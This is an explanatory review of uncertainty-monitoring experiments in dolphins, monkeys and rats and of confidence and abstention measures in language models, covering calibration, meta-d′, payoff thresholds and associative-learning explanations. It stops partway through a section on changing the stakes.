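# Uncertainty monitoring in animals and self-knowledge in language models

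## What uncertainty-monitoring experiments ask and how confidence is measured

Uncertainty monitoring is the ability to detect that one's own answer is likely to be wrong and to act on that, for instance by declining a question, betting less or looking for more information first. Psychologists consider it a form of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. Other animals cannot report their doubts in words as people can, so experimenters have had to infer doubt from behaviour since the first study of this kind, on a bottlenosed dolphin, appeared in 1995.

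In many uncertainty-monitoring experiments, the subject faces a *primary task*, a test of perception, memory or knowledge whose answers the experimenter can score as right or wrong. Instead of answering, the subject can choose the *uncertainty response*, which cancels the test, usually in exchange for a small or delayed reward or an easier trial. Researchers now run similar experiments on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. A model can decline a question, pass it to someone else or reply that it does not know, all of which are usually called *abstention*.

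Dolphins, monkeys and rats decline hard trials more often than easy ones, and language models often abstain more on questions they would get wrong. Researchers disagree about when such a pattern shows that the subject knows it does not know.

### Being uncertain, acting on it and knowing it

Suppose a monkey must pick the picture it saw a minute ago from a set of four. If its memory has faded so much that it doesn't strongly favour any one picture, the monkey is uncertain, even if it has no insight into its own memory. The monkey acts on its uncertainty if the faded memory makes it more likely to decline the test. It knows that it is uncertain only if it also registers, in some form, that its memory has faded.

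Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, trace the gap between the first condition and the last to the psychologist Josef Perner, who distinguished being in a state from knowing that one is in it and considered this the hardest problem for any behavioural test. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, point out that experiments measure "behaviour about behaviour", a decision that depends on another decision. Such a decision need not involve any representation of the subject's own thinking. For example, a person who has just judged whether a faint light was present can rate her confidence from how dim the display looked. Philosophers disagree about how much self-representation "knowing" requires.

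A behavioural definition avoids that quarrel. Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, sets four criteria that a laboratory demonstration must meet, and illustrates them with a student sitting an exam:

1. There is a primary behaviour that an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency, such as her answers.
2. That behaviour varies. A student who gets everything right gives the experimenter nothing to correlate.
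3. There is a secondary behaviour from which an observer can infer monitoring or control, such as skipping questions.
4. The experimenter checks explicitly that the two go together: were the questions she skipped the ones she could not have answered?

The check is most powerful, Hampton adds, when the experimenter controls what the subject knows, teaching some of the answers and withholding others.

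Several species meet all four criteria, but this does not establish the mechanism. Hampton lists four possible mechanisms: learned responses to features of the test, learned responses to the subject's own hesitation, competition between responses, and introspection.

The same criteria apply unchanged to language models, and they are useful there because the term "metacognition" is often used loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, found that papers on language models often apply it to any reflection on an output followed by revision. But even the requirement of a scorable answer can cause problems. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, had a program mark free-text answers to trivia questions and later compared its marks with 1,200 human judgements. The program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it failed when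 the right name was inside a longer sentence. After the correction, the model whose confidence had looked most informative fell from first to third of four.

### What reward can teach

According to the *associative explanation*, the main alternative to a metacognitive interpretation, the animal has learned links between stimuli, responses and rewards and does not monitor itself.

Animals repeat responses that bring food and give up responses that bring nothing or a time-out. A cue that signals which response will be rewarded is a *discriminative stimulus*: if pressing a lever brings food only while a light is on, a rat learns to press only when it sees the light. Learning also spreads to similar cues, which is called *generalisation*. *SSCC TD*, a modelling paper on conditioning, retells Pavlov's example of a dog that received food after a luminous circle and none after a square. At first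 the dog salivated to both shapes, but after further training it responded only to the circle. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* describes generalisation along a continuous dimension, such as pitch, as a curve that peaks around the trained stimulus and falls as the stimuli grow less similar to it, with a steeper slope indicating finer discrimination.

Suppose an animal sorts tones into "high" and "low" but may decline to answer. It makes most of its errors near the boundary, so either answer earns little there on average, while declining always earns a modest reward. The animal can learn to decline in that range of pitches just as the rat learned to press when the light was on, and it will generalise the habit to neighbouring tones. This explanation does not require doubt. A language model could acquire a similar habit in training if questions with a certain topic or wording had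 usually been paired with "I don't know".

Reward learning and self-monitoring may be compatible. Hampton points out that a private state, such as the weakness of a memory, might itself serve as a discriminative stimulus and follow the same laws as an external one, such as a light. Evidence that an animal learned to decline through reward therefore does little by itself to settle whether the animal was monitoring itself. To settle that, researchers need to know which signal the response came to depend on.

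### Three outputs of a language model

In a language model there are three places to look for confidence. The model produces text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. These are its *token probabilities*. For a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and "4" at the point where the answer is due. For a free answer of L tokens, Cacioli averages the logarithm of each token's probability given the tokens before it:

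(1/L) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(t_L | t₁ … t_L₋₁)]

He concedes that this number partly reflects fluency, since a phrase can be probable because it is common. Another method has the model judge whether its own answer is true and compares the probabilities of "true" and "false".

*Verbal confidence* is the confidence a model states in words or numbers, such as "I'm not sure" or "70%". Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that token-based measures consistently separate right from wrong answers better than verbal confidence does. Stated numbers also cluster. In work that Cacioli cites, more than 78% of responses on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round values.

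The remaining output, abstention, is the closest counterpart to what animals do because it is an action. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) built a game around delegating questions to avoid relying on models' self-reports.

These outputs can disagree. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured all three on the same 1,000 four-choice questions in four models, including GPT-4o. They first recorded token probabilities without giving the models an option to decline. In a separate pass, they showed each model its own answer and had it choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then asked the questions again with abstention as a fifth option. Token-based and verbal confidence correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, each measure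 still predicted abstention after accounting for the other, even though verbal confidence was worse at predicting whether the answer was right. A finding about one output is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, a model whose stated confidence is inaccurate may still abstain sensibly.

### When declining pays

How often a subject ought to decline depends on the payoffs. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer cost k points and declining earn 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

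p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

This is greater than zero only if

p > k/(1 + k)

When k = 0, as in an exam that does not deduct points for errors, the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than a blank. When k = 2, the threshold is 2/3. A subject with a 60% chance of being right would then lose 0.2 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.8), and one with a 70% chance would gain 0.1 (0.7 − 0.6).

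*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule but starts with a confidence threshold t and sets the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). The paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. Its formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3. In animal experiments, declining usually earns something too. If declining earns d points and a wrong answer loses k points, the threshold rises to (k + d)/(1 + k).

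How often a subject declines is weak evidence of self-knowledge unless we know the payoffs, or what the subject takes them to be. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its rescaled token-based confidence was about 77%. That would be the right switching point if an error lost about 3.3 points. But the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option (all of them had one) and the advice "It's better to be safe than sorry", so the threshold reflects the instructions as well as the model.

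The rule also doesn't specify where the estimate of p comes from, so an animal that estimates p from the pitch of a tone can earn the same score as one that estimates it from its own hesitation.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and the actual rate of success. With perfect calibration, 75% of the answers given with 75% confidence are right. Computer scientists often summarise calibration as expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

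*Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates a subject's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever its average confidence. A subject can have perfect calibration without any sensitivity, or the reverse. Cacioli imagines a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the opposite example, a subject that reports 100% confidence whenever it is right and 99% whenever it is wrong. It is extremely overconfident about its errors, but anyone who knew this pattern could identify every one.

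Compare Cacioli's uniform model with a second subject that also gets 90 of 100 questions right but uses two levels of confidence:

| | Confidence 95% | Confidence 70% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |

This subject is also perfectly calibrated, since 76 of 80 is 95% and 14 of 20 is 70%. Both subjects have the same accuracy, average confidence and calibration error. If an error loses 9 points, the threshold for answering is 90%. The uniform subject then scores 0 whether it answers every question (90 − 90) or declines them all. The second subject answers only the 80 questions on which it is 95% confident and scores 76 − 36 = 40 points.

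The *type-2 ROC curve* measures the difference. "Type 1" refers to judgements about the world and "type 2" to judgements about one's own answers. Fleming and Lau (2014) explain how to construct the curve in *How to measure metacognition*. A cut-off divides high from low confidence. The type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers with high confidence, here 76/90 or 0.84, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, here 4/10 or 0.40. Each possible cut-off gives one point on the curve. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.72 for the subject in the table and 0.5, or chance level, for the uniform one.

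One weakness of this area is that it tends to rise when the primary task gets easier. A subject at chance on a two-choice task cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because the right ones are flukes. *Meta-d′* corrects for this with signal detection theory, which treats each trial as a noisy quantity of internal evidence. Two kinds of stimulus produce two overlapping bell curves of evidence, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

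d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the rates come from the primary task, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A subject that reports a signal on 84% of the trials that contain one, and on 16% of those that do not, has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings, where an ideal observer uses all the evidence when rating confidence. If meta-d′ is 1.4, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, or M-ratio, is 0.7, and the confidence ratings do not reflect 30% of the evidence behind the decisions.

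Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was missing a "the", using at least 10,000 sentences for each estimate. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. The area under the type-2 curve, by contrast, largely followed d′, and in one comparison it ranked two models in the opposite order from the M-ratio. The M-ratio measures how much information the ratings carry, whatever process produced them, and Servajean and Servajean do not claim that a high ratio reveals genuine self-monitoring.

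Meta-d′ also has limits. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on human data and found none perfect. Many depended strongly on task performance, and most apply only to two-choice tasks. Cacioli argues that meta-d′ is undefined for open-ended questions because the subject never chooses between two fixed alternatives; calculating it anyway forces the ratio close to 1. He instead measures the fraction of uncertainty about correctness that the confidence signal removes. That fraction is 0 for the uniform subject and about 0.14 for the subject in the table. The four small models he tested scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on one set of trivia questions.

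All these measures require a scorable answer on every trial, and a subject that declines a trial gives no answer. If an experiment offers only an uncertainty response, the low-confidence column of the table stays empty unless the experimenter also runs *forced tests*, which the subject cannot decline.

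## Declining hard perceptual judgements: dolphins, macaques and vision-language models

The first uncertainty-monitoring experiments used primary tasks from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical quantities such as pitch to what a subject perceives. These tasks work well because the experimenter can make them as hard as necessary. For example, any listener will start to confuse two tones if they are close enough in pitch.

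### The dolphin's third response

In the 1995 study, the psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues played tones to a bottlenosed dolphin named Natua. On half of the trials the tone was exactly 2,100 Hz, and the correct response was to touch a paddle that meant "High". On the rest it was between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz, and the correct response was "Low". Natua got a fish for a correct choice and usually a time-out for an error. The experimenters varied the pitch of the low tones to find the smallest difference Natua could hear.

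Natua also had a third response, which cancelled the trial and moved him on to an easy one. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, stress that this response earned no food itself, but it gave him a good chance of a fish on the next trial.

Natua answered "Low" to most of the clearly lower tones and "High" to most of the 2,100 Hz tones. The two answers were equally common at about 2,080 Hz, which was his threshold. He declined most often very close to this threshold. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, put the peak in declining at 14 Hz below the High tone, or about an eighth of the distance between neighbouring piano keys. Human listeners given a similar task in the 1995 study showed a nearly identical pattern, declining sparingly and mainly on the hardest trials, near their own thresholds.

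Natua's swimming changed too. On easy trials he approached the paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. On hard ones he slowed down, wavered between the paddles, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch of the tone rated these behaviours, and in a statistical analysis a single factor, hesitancy, explained most of them. Hesitancy varied with pitch in the same way as declining did. Smith, Jackson and Church argue that a dolphin with three well-learned responses to three kinds of tone would have had no reason to waver over any of the tones. But Natua could also have learned to use his own wavering as a cue to decline.

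### Macaques and pixel density

Two years later the same group moved from sound to vision and from one dolphin to two rhesus macaques. *The uncertain response in humans and animals* (Smith, Shields and colleagues, 1997) describes experiments in which each trial showed a box of lit pixels on a computer screen. The correct response was "dense" if the box contained exactly 2,950 pixels and "sparse" if it contained fewer. As in the dolphin study, a third response let the subject skip to an easier trial.

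The experimenters ran two versions of the task. In the threshold version, which concentrates trials near the limit of what the subject can distinguish, the two monkeys and the human participants selectively declined the difficult trials. The other version used a fixed set of densities (the method of constant stimuli). Some people again declined the hard trials, but one used the decline response rarely and badly, and the monkeys differed from one another to a similar degree. The person who rarely declined could presumably still feel doubt, so a subject's failure to decline is poor evidence that it cannot monitor its uncertainty. The same caution applies to capuchin monkeys, which, unlike macaques, do not show this kind of behaviour, according to Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* (2014).

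The people said they had responded "sparse" or "dense" because of how the box looked, but had chosen the third response because they themselves felt unsure or did not know the answer. Smith, Shields and Washburn (2004), in *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition*, use these reports to support a similar interpretation of the monkeys' behaviour.

The inference from people to monkeys is weaker than the match between their curves suggests, because people and monkeys can learn the purpose of a response in different ways. In a later memory experiment by the same group, which Smith (2003) discusses in *Why Cognitive Psychologists Should Know Comparative Psychology*, the instructions told people to use the third response when their memory was unclear. A monkey has to discover the use of the response from its consequences. A person and a monkey could therefore decline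 the same trials, the person because of an instruction to decline when unsure and the monkey because declining had led to better outcomes.

### A third response in signal detection theory

Signal detection theory explains why declining peaks at the boundary. Because perception is noisy, the same tone sounds slightly higher on some trials than on others. A listener with two responses needs one cut-off, and answers "High" if the tone sounds higher than the cut-off and "Low" if it sounds lower. A listener with three responses needs two cut-offs, c₁ and c₂, and declines when the perceived pitch falls between them.

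If the perceived pitch of a tone has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of declining is

P(decline) = Φ((c₂ − μ)/σ) − Φ((c₁ − μ)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. This chance is greatest when μ is halfway between the two cut-offs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dolphin hears pitch with a standard deviation of 10 Hz and has cut-offs at 2,080 and 2,090 Hz:

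| Tone | "Low" | Decline | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,060 Hz | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 2,075 Hz | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| 2,085 Hz | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 2,100 Hz | 2% | 14% | 84% |

These invented numbers produce the same general shape as Natua's results. "Low" gives way to "High", and declining peaks where the two cross.

The cut-offs should depend on the payoffs. On a two-choice task, the better answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so declining is worthwhile only if the payoffs make answering worthwhile only above some higher chance. Suppose that threshold is two thirds. The subject should then decline at every perceived pitch for which the chance that "High" is correct lies between one third and two thirds. If the penalty for errors shrinks, the two cut-offs move closer together. Once they meet, the subject never declines, although it hears the tones no better than before. The person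 who seldom escaped in the macaque study may have had cut-offs close together.

Researchers can estimate the cut-offs from behaviour. For a monkey that could decline memory tests, Smith simulated 226,981 subjects with different cut-offs, ran each through 8,000 trials and looked for the one whose results best matched the monkey's. The evidence in that task was the strength of a memory instead of a pitch, but the mathematics was the same.

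Signal detection theory does not show whether the subject knows that it is uncertain. In the model, "decline" is a region on the same scale as "Low" and "High", and the subject only needs to register where on that scale the tone seems to fall. An electronic device that measured pitch with some error and had two fixed cut-offs would reproduce the table exactly, but the model could equally describe a dolphin that notices its doubt and acts on it.

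### Hard trials with recognisable stimuli

Natua and the macaques declined the trials on which they were likely to err, as Hampton's criteria require. But every hard trial in the dolphin study had a tone just below 2,100 Hz, and every hard trial in the density task had a box of nearly 2,950 pixels. This weakens the evidence because it leaves both results open to the associative explanation.

The experimenters accepted this criticism. In their 2009 review, Smith and colleagues point out that Natua mostly received time-outs for the tones near threshold, whereas declining led to an easy trial. Those tones, and the "High" and "Low" responses to them, may have become slightly unpleasant, and he may have declined those trials to avoid them. Critics later built this idea into formal models that reproduced the observed curves.

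Ten years later, Smith and colleagues were much less willing to concede the point. They doubted that any known auditory system could pick out a separate class of tones an eighth of a semitone below the High tone, especially when the tones came about a minute apart with a trainer's signals and rewards in between. If Natua could not recognise such a class, he could not have learned a special response to it. They also argued that near threshold a high or a low tone may produce the same sensation, so neither response is reliably correct and the animal needs a slower, deliberate process to decide.

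The argument from hearing is weaker than it looks. The imaginary dolphin in the table above never recognises a tone as 2,085 Hz and declines that tone on only 38% of trials, yet declining still peaks at exactly 2,085 Hz because the curve averages over many trials. The associative explanation of declining near a boundary doesn't need a sharply defined third class of tones either. The unreliable link between sensation and correct response is a better argument for a distinctive state at threshold, but it leaves open whether the animal represents that state as its own ignorance.

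A more direct reply was to change the task so that no particular stimulus was hard in itself. In a 1997 experiment described in the 2009 review, Wendy Shields and colleagues showed monkeys two rectangles of lit pixels and had them judge whether the densities were the same or different. The experiment mixed trials at several overall densities, so a rectangle from an easy pair on one trial could be part of a hard pair on another. The monkeys still declined most when the difference was barely detectable, and their pattern of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six people.

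This rules out the simplest associative explanation, in which a monkey avoids boxes of a certain density, but the monkey could still have learned to respond to small differences. A camera could measure the difference between two rectangles from the screen alone, without any information about the monkey. The 2009 review acknowledges that some critics will call even an abstract relation a stimulus, but argues that if everything counts as a stimulus, human doubt must also count as a conditioned response.

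### The same task for artificial systems

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, directly adapted the animal procedure to test two kinds of AI system. These were vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error from rewards. The systems had to discriminate between two stimuli that varied in similarity. They were rewarded for a correct choice and punished for a wrong one, but could also choose neither. The researchers measured how often each system declined and how this changed with similarity. In a one-page conference abstract that gives no figures, they report "some limited evidence" that the systems monitor their own uncertainty.

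Even a strong result from this design would share the dolphin study's weakness, because similarity is a property of the stimuli. The problem is especially clear with the reinforcement learning agents, which could learn from rewards to decline similar pairs, just as the associative explanation says animals do.

*How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five small vision-language models on questions about scenes as visibility fell, in fog and under water. One version of the test offered the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". When fog had cut visibility to 7.8 metres, four of the models chose it on 85% to 97% of the questions. Their abstention reached its halfway point at about the same visibility as their loss of accuracy, or while the view was still clearer. On these measurements they resemble Natua, as they declined where they were liable to fail.

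The wording of the option mattered a lot for some models. When it was "I don't know", the smaller of two Qwen models abstained on 53% of the questions at 7.8 metres instead of 85%, and its abstention rate under water never exceeded 30%. Two others, Gemma-E2B and Qwen-4B, behaved much the same with either wording. The fifth model, Smol-2.2B, answered that the image was too unclear on 96% of the questions even when it was perfectly clear.

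In signal detection terms, a change of wording can move the cut-offs while the evidence stays the same. The wordings also differ in meaning. "The image is too unclear" describes the picture, and a model can choose it correctly in the same way that it can say a car is red, whereas "I don't know" is about the model. But because fog is visible, a model could learn to give either answer to foggy pictures.

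Experimenters can also set the cut-offs on purpose. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), the model Qwen 2.5 7B first answered a question about visual contrast. It then saw the image, the question and its own answer again, and chose whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The researchers wrote the prompt to make both choices frequent so that they could compare them with the model's internal confidence signals. They were not trying to maximise the score. The informative result in such an experiment is therefore which answers the model abandons.

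Permission to decline had a large effect on slightly older models too. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) added increasing amounts of random noise to 1,000 photographs and had models sort them into ten categories. When the models had no option to decline, their accuracy fell as the noise increased. When instructed to return "unknown" for ambiguous images, they rejected more of the noisier ones and were considerably more accurate on the rest. Llama 3.2 11B, for example, labelled a noisy photograph of a cat as a dog until the prompt allowed it to answer "unknown". Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o-mini rejected the same photograph even when the prompt didn't offer that option.

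Wang and Nalisnick also looked for a sign of uncertainty in the models themselves. They had a model describe the same image several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. The descriptions varied more for ambiguous images, which models were also more likely to reject. Because this variation is in the model's responses, it is a better candidate for an internal signal than the noise in the image. But in this experiment, the noise could have caused both the variation and the rejections.

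Pictures of galaxies partly separate the two, because a clean picture can still be hard to classify. For one galaxy, human annotators disagreed about whether it had spiral arms, but the model's descriptions hardly varied. Allowing the models to answer "unknown" did not make them reliable on this kind of specialised task. Wang and Nalisnick attribute this to a lack of expert knowledge, since a model that cannot recognise why a galaxy is ambiguous has no basis for answering "unknown". Models that had learned to reject pictures that look damaged would probably fail here too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give the same undamaged pictures to two models that make different mistakes, and check whether each declines the pictures that it gets wrong itself.

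## Whether reward history alone explains why animals decline

Natua may simply have learned to avoid the tones that brought him time-outs. Several psychologists have built mathematical models of this idea, which calculate what an animal with a given reward history should do. The models reproduce much of the behaviour that looks metacognitive, but researchers disagree about how much that proves.

### How rewards could lead an animal to decline

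In an associative model, each possible response to a stimulus has a *response strength*, which rises when the response brings a reward and falls when it brings a penalty. Most current theories of associative learning, as Heyes explains in *Simple minds* (2012), tie this change to *prediction error*, the difference between the outcome an animal expected and the outcome it got. In a simple version, the strength V moves part of the way towards each new outcome r:

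V ← V + α(r − V)

The prediction error is r − V, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that error added to V on each trial. If α is 0.1 and V starts at 0, winning 1 point raises V to 0.1, and losing 2 points on the next trial lowers it to −0.11. After many trials V fluctuates around the average outcome.

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2 and declining earns nothing. An animal that is right with probability p then averages 3p − 2 points per answer. For three stimuli of different difficulty, the strengths settle near these values:

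| Stimulus | Chance of being right | Strength of answering | Strength of declining | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | Answers |
| Medium | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | Answers |
| Hard | 0.55 | −0.35 | 0 | Declines |

The animal declines only the hard stimulus, which is the best policy when the threshold for answering is 2/3. It does this by keeping a running average of what each response has earned and making the response with the highest average. No step in that process estimates the animal's chance of being right or represents uncertainty, and only the experimenter knows the probabilities in the table. The same process would teach the animal to avoid a food that had made it sick. Developers can use rewards in a similar way to train a language model to decline.

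The strength of −0.35 partly reflects how often the animal is wrong, since it would be higher with fewer errors. But it also depends on the size of the reward. If a right answer to the hard stimulus earned 3 points instead of 1, the strength would rise to 0.75 and the animal would start answering, although it would be wrong just as often.

Because strength generalises, the animal may also decline new stimuli. A stimulus halfway between medium and hard might take on a strength of about −0.05, the average of the medium and hard strengths. That is low enough that the animal would decline.

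### Three models of the same behaviour

The group that ran the dolphin experiment built one of the models to find out how much of its own evidence association could explain. In this model, which Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008) present in *The comparative study of metacognition*, an answer such as "sparse" is strongest for stimuli that clearly call for it and weakens exponentially towards the boundary. Declining is equally strong for every stimulus because its outcome is always the same. The simulated animal perceives each stimulus with some error and makes the strongest response. Near the boundary, both answers are weaker than declining, so the animal declines.

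Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, fitted a model of this type to about 3,000 trials by a macaque named Murph. On each trial, Murph classified a box as sparse (pixel density levels 1 to 30) or dense (levels 31 to 60), or declined and moved to the next trial without food or feedback. The model's two adjustable numbers set how steeply the strengths fall and the strength of declining. Its predictions differed from the 180 observed proportions (three responses at each of 60 levels) by less than 0.02 on average.

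The model gives no reason why declining should have that particular strength, a gap that Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) point out in *Metacognition in animals*. Their own *behavioural economic model* derives the strengths from payoffs. The animal perceives a stimulus with some error, has learned what each response earns on average at each perceived value, and makes the response that earns most. If x is the perceived length of a signal and a right answer earns an amount A of food, the payoff for answering "short" is

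Q(x) = P(short | x) × A

The animal doesn't need to calculate the probability in this formula, even though it looks like an estimate of confidence. It can get the same number by averaging the food it has received for answering "short" at x.

Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti applied the model to a 2007 experiment in which Foote and Crystal had rats classify signals of 2 to 8 seconds as shorter or longer than 4 seconds. Declining earned half as much food as a right answer, and a wrong answer earned nothing. At first the model never declined, because even a guess earned as much on average as declining. The model declined only when the researchers added risk aversion, the preference of many animals for a fixed amount of food over a gamble with the same average. They gave an amount A the subjective value A^c, with c below 1. Declining is then better whenever

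p < (1/2)^c

With the best-fitting c of 0.46, the model declines when its better answer has less than about a 73% chance of being right.

The fitted model declined more often as the signals got closer to 4 seconds, as the rats did. It was also more accurate on tests it took by choice than on forced tests. Researchers usually treat both patterns as signs of metacognition. But the rats declined the easiest signals more often than the model did, and having a choice improved their accuracy only on the hardest signals, while it improved the model's accuracy on all of them.

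Memory tests are harder for the model to explain. Monkeys that see a picture, wait and then have to pick it out decline more often after longer waits. Jozefowiez and colleagues treated forgetting as noise that grows with time, but their model declined more often as the wait grew and then less often. It declines only when the remembered value lies between two fixed cut-offs, and at long waits the noise spreads the remembered values so widely that fewer fall in that range. The researchers fixed this by letting the model learn separate payoffs for each waiting time. That produced the right pattern, but only by giving the animal a second cue, elapsed time, which an outside observer could also measure. They also expect the model to have difficulty explaining how monkeys carry confidence judgements over from a perceptual task to a memory task, because the two tasks may have too little in common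 for strengths to generalise.

Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*, used a reinforcement-learning model that updates the strength of each response to each stimulus during training. He applied it to experiments that withhold feedback on individual trials, which Smith's group had designed to rule out associative explanations.

### Declining without a reward

Many experiments gave animals food for declining. *The comparative study of metacognition* warns that this supports associative learning, since an animal may come to like the response. One remedy is to stop rewarding animals for declining. In their 2009 review, Smith and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which Michael Beran and others showed two rhesus monkeys arrays of dots. The monkeys judged whether each array had more or fewer dots than a central number. No array had exactly that number. Declining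 brought no food, token, hint or easy trial, only the next randomly chosen trial. The monkeys still declined most often when the number of dots was close to the central number.

This removes the attraction of a reward, but an animal can still learn to decline in order to avoid penalties. In the worked example, declining earns 0, and the animal still declines because answering the hard stimulus has a strength of −0.35. Jozefowiez and colleagues don't object to rewarding the uncertainty response. They point out that if errors carry no penalty and declining earns nothing, even someone who knows she doesn't know the answer should guess. On this view, the payoffs determine whether any animal declines, metacognitive or not, and the question is what information it uses to choose.

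Some associative theorists add that declining gets an animal to its next reward sooner because it avoids time-outs. Smith and colleagues reply that this is true only if the animal declines selectively. An animal that declined every trial in such a task would never eat, and one that declined easy trials would delay its food. To benefit, an animal must already be able to tell which trials are risky. They are right, but an associative model gives the animal a way to tell, because answering has a low strength on risky trials.

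Results from capuchin monkeys are harder to explain by association alone. Beran's team gave six capuchins boxes with 42 levels of pixel density. In one version of the task, a "middle" response earned food for intermediate boxes, and the capuchins learned it easily. In the other, an uncertainty response let them skip the same boxes, and they hardly ever used it. The researchers then removed the easiest boxes and lengthened the time-out for an error to 90 seconds, long enough to complete about 30 correct trials. Five of the six still rarely declined. If animals learn to decline from its consequences, as they learn any other response, we would expect these capuchins to have learned it. However, the middle response earned food, while the uncertainty response only prevented a wait, and animals may learn more slowly from avoiding a penalty than from receiving food. The result is therefore evidence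 against the idea that any animal capable of reward learning will learn to decline, but it doesn't show how macaques do it.

### Holding back the feedback

In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals*, Smith, Redford and colleagues (2006) gave monkeys no feedback on individual trials, to keep them from learning which stimuli led to penalties. Each monkey completed a block of trials judging boxes as sparse or dense, then received all its food rewards for the block, followed by all its time-outs, so it had no obvious way to connect a time-out with the box that had caused it.

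One of the two monkeys still declined adaptively. The researchers had sorted the boxes into 26 bins, with the correct boundary between bins 13 and 14, but this monkey behaved as though the boundary were at bin 9, so he got many of the boxes just above bin 9 wrong. When he answered, he was right 95% of the time at bin 6 and only 24% of the time at bin 13, yet he declined both equally often. With the payoffs of the worked example, answering would be worth 0.85 points at bin 6 and −1.28 at bin 13, so an animal guided by what it had earned at each density should have declined bin 13 far more often. Instead, his declining followed his own decision boundary, peaking around bin 9 and falling away on both sides.

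This is the best evidence in the debate that declining can occur independently of reward history. But the monkey did briefly receive trial-by-trial feedback at the start of each new task, on the sparsest and densest boxes. The response strengths he learned there could have generalised to the boxes in between, with "sparse" weakening as density increased and "dense" weakening as it decreased. Both would be weak at his own boundary between the two, so declining would be the strongest response there even if he had never learned anything about those particular boxes. The experiment rules out the explanation that the monkey tracked how each density had been rewarded, but generalised response strength remains a possible explanation.

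Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, made generalisation more difficult by moving monkeys and people through a series of quite different tasks, again with feedback only at the end of each block. A monkey that had learned to judge pixel density might next have to judge the lengths of lines or the roundness of ellipses, and in some tasks density was no help. The monkeys still used the uncertainty response for the most difficult trials. The researchers concluded that low-level associative learning could not explain this and that the monkeys were monitoring their decisions.

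Le Pelley showed that his associative model could reproduce their key findings, along with several others that researchers had presented as problems for such models. Deferring feedback is therefore not a complete control. The monkeys always had deferred feedback on the most difficult trials, but an associative learner can carry over associative strengths from easier ones. To exclude that, an experimenter would need to know everything the animal had learned before immediate feedback stopped, including what it had learned about declining.

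### Changing the stakes

Another approach changes the penalty for an error rather than the stimuli. Zakrzewski, Perdue and colleagues (2014) argue in *Cashing out* that most experiments hold risks and rewards constant, which may encourage inflexible, conditioned responses. They had macaques and people accumulate rewards over successive trials. Subjects lost the accumulated rewards if they made an error, but could cash out to keep them.

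The best choice for the same stimulus then changes during the session. Suppose the subject has R rewards at stake and considers only the current trial. Cashing out secures R, and a right answer would bring the total to R + 1, so answering pays only if

p(R + 1) > R, or p > R/(R + 1)

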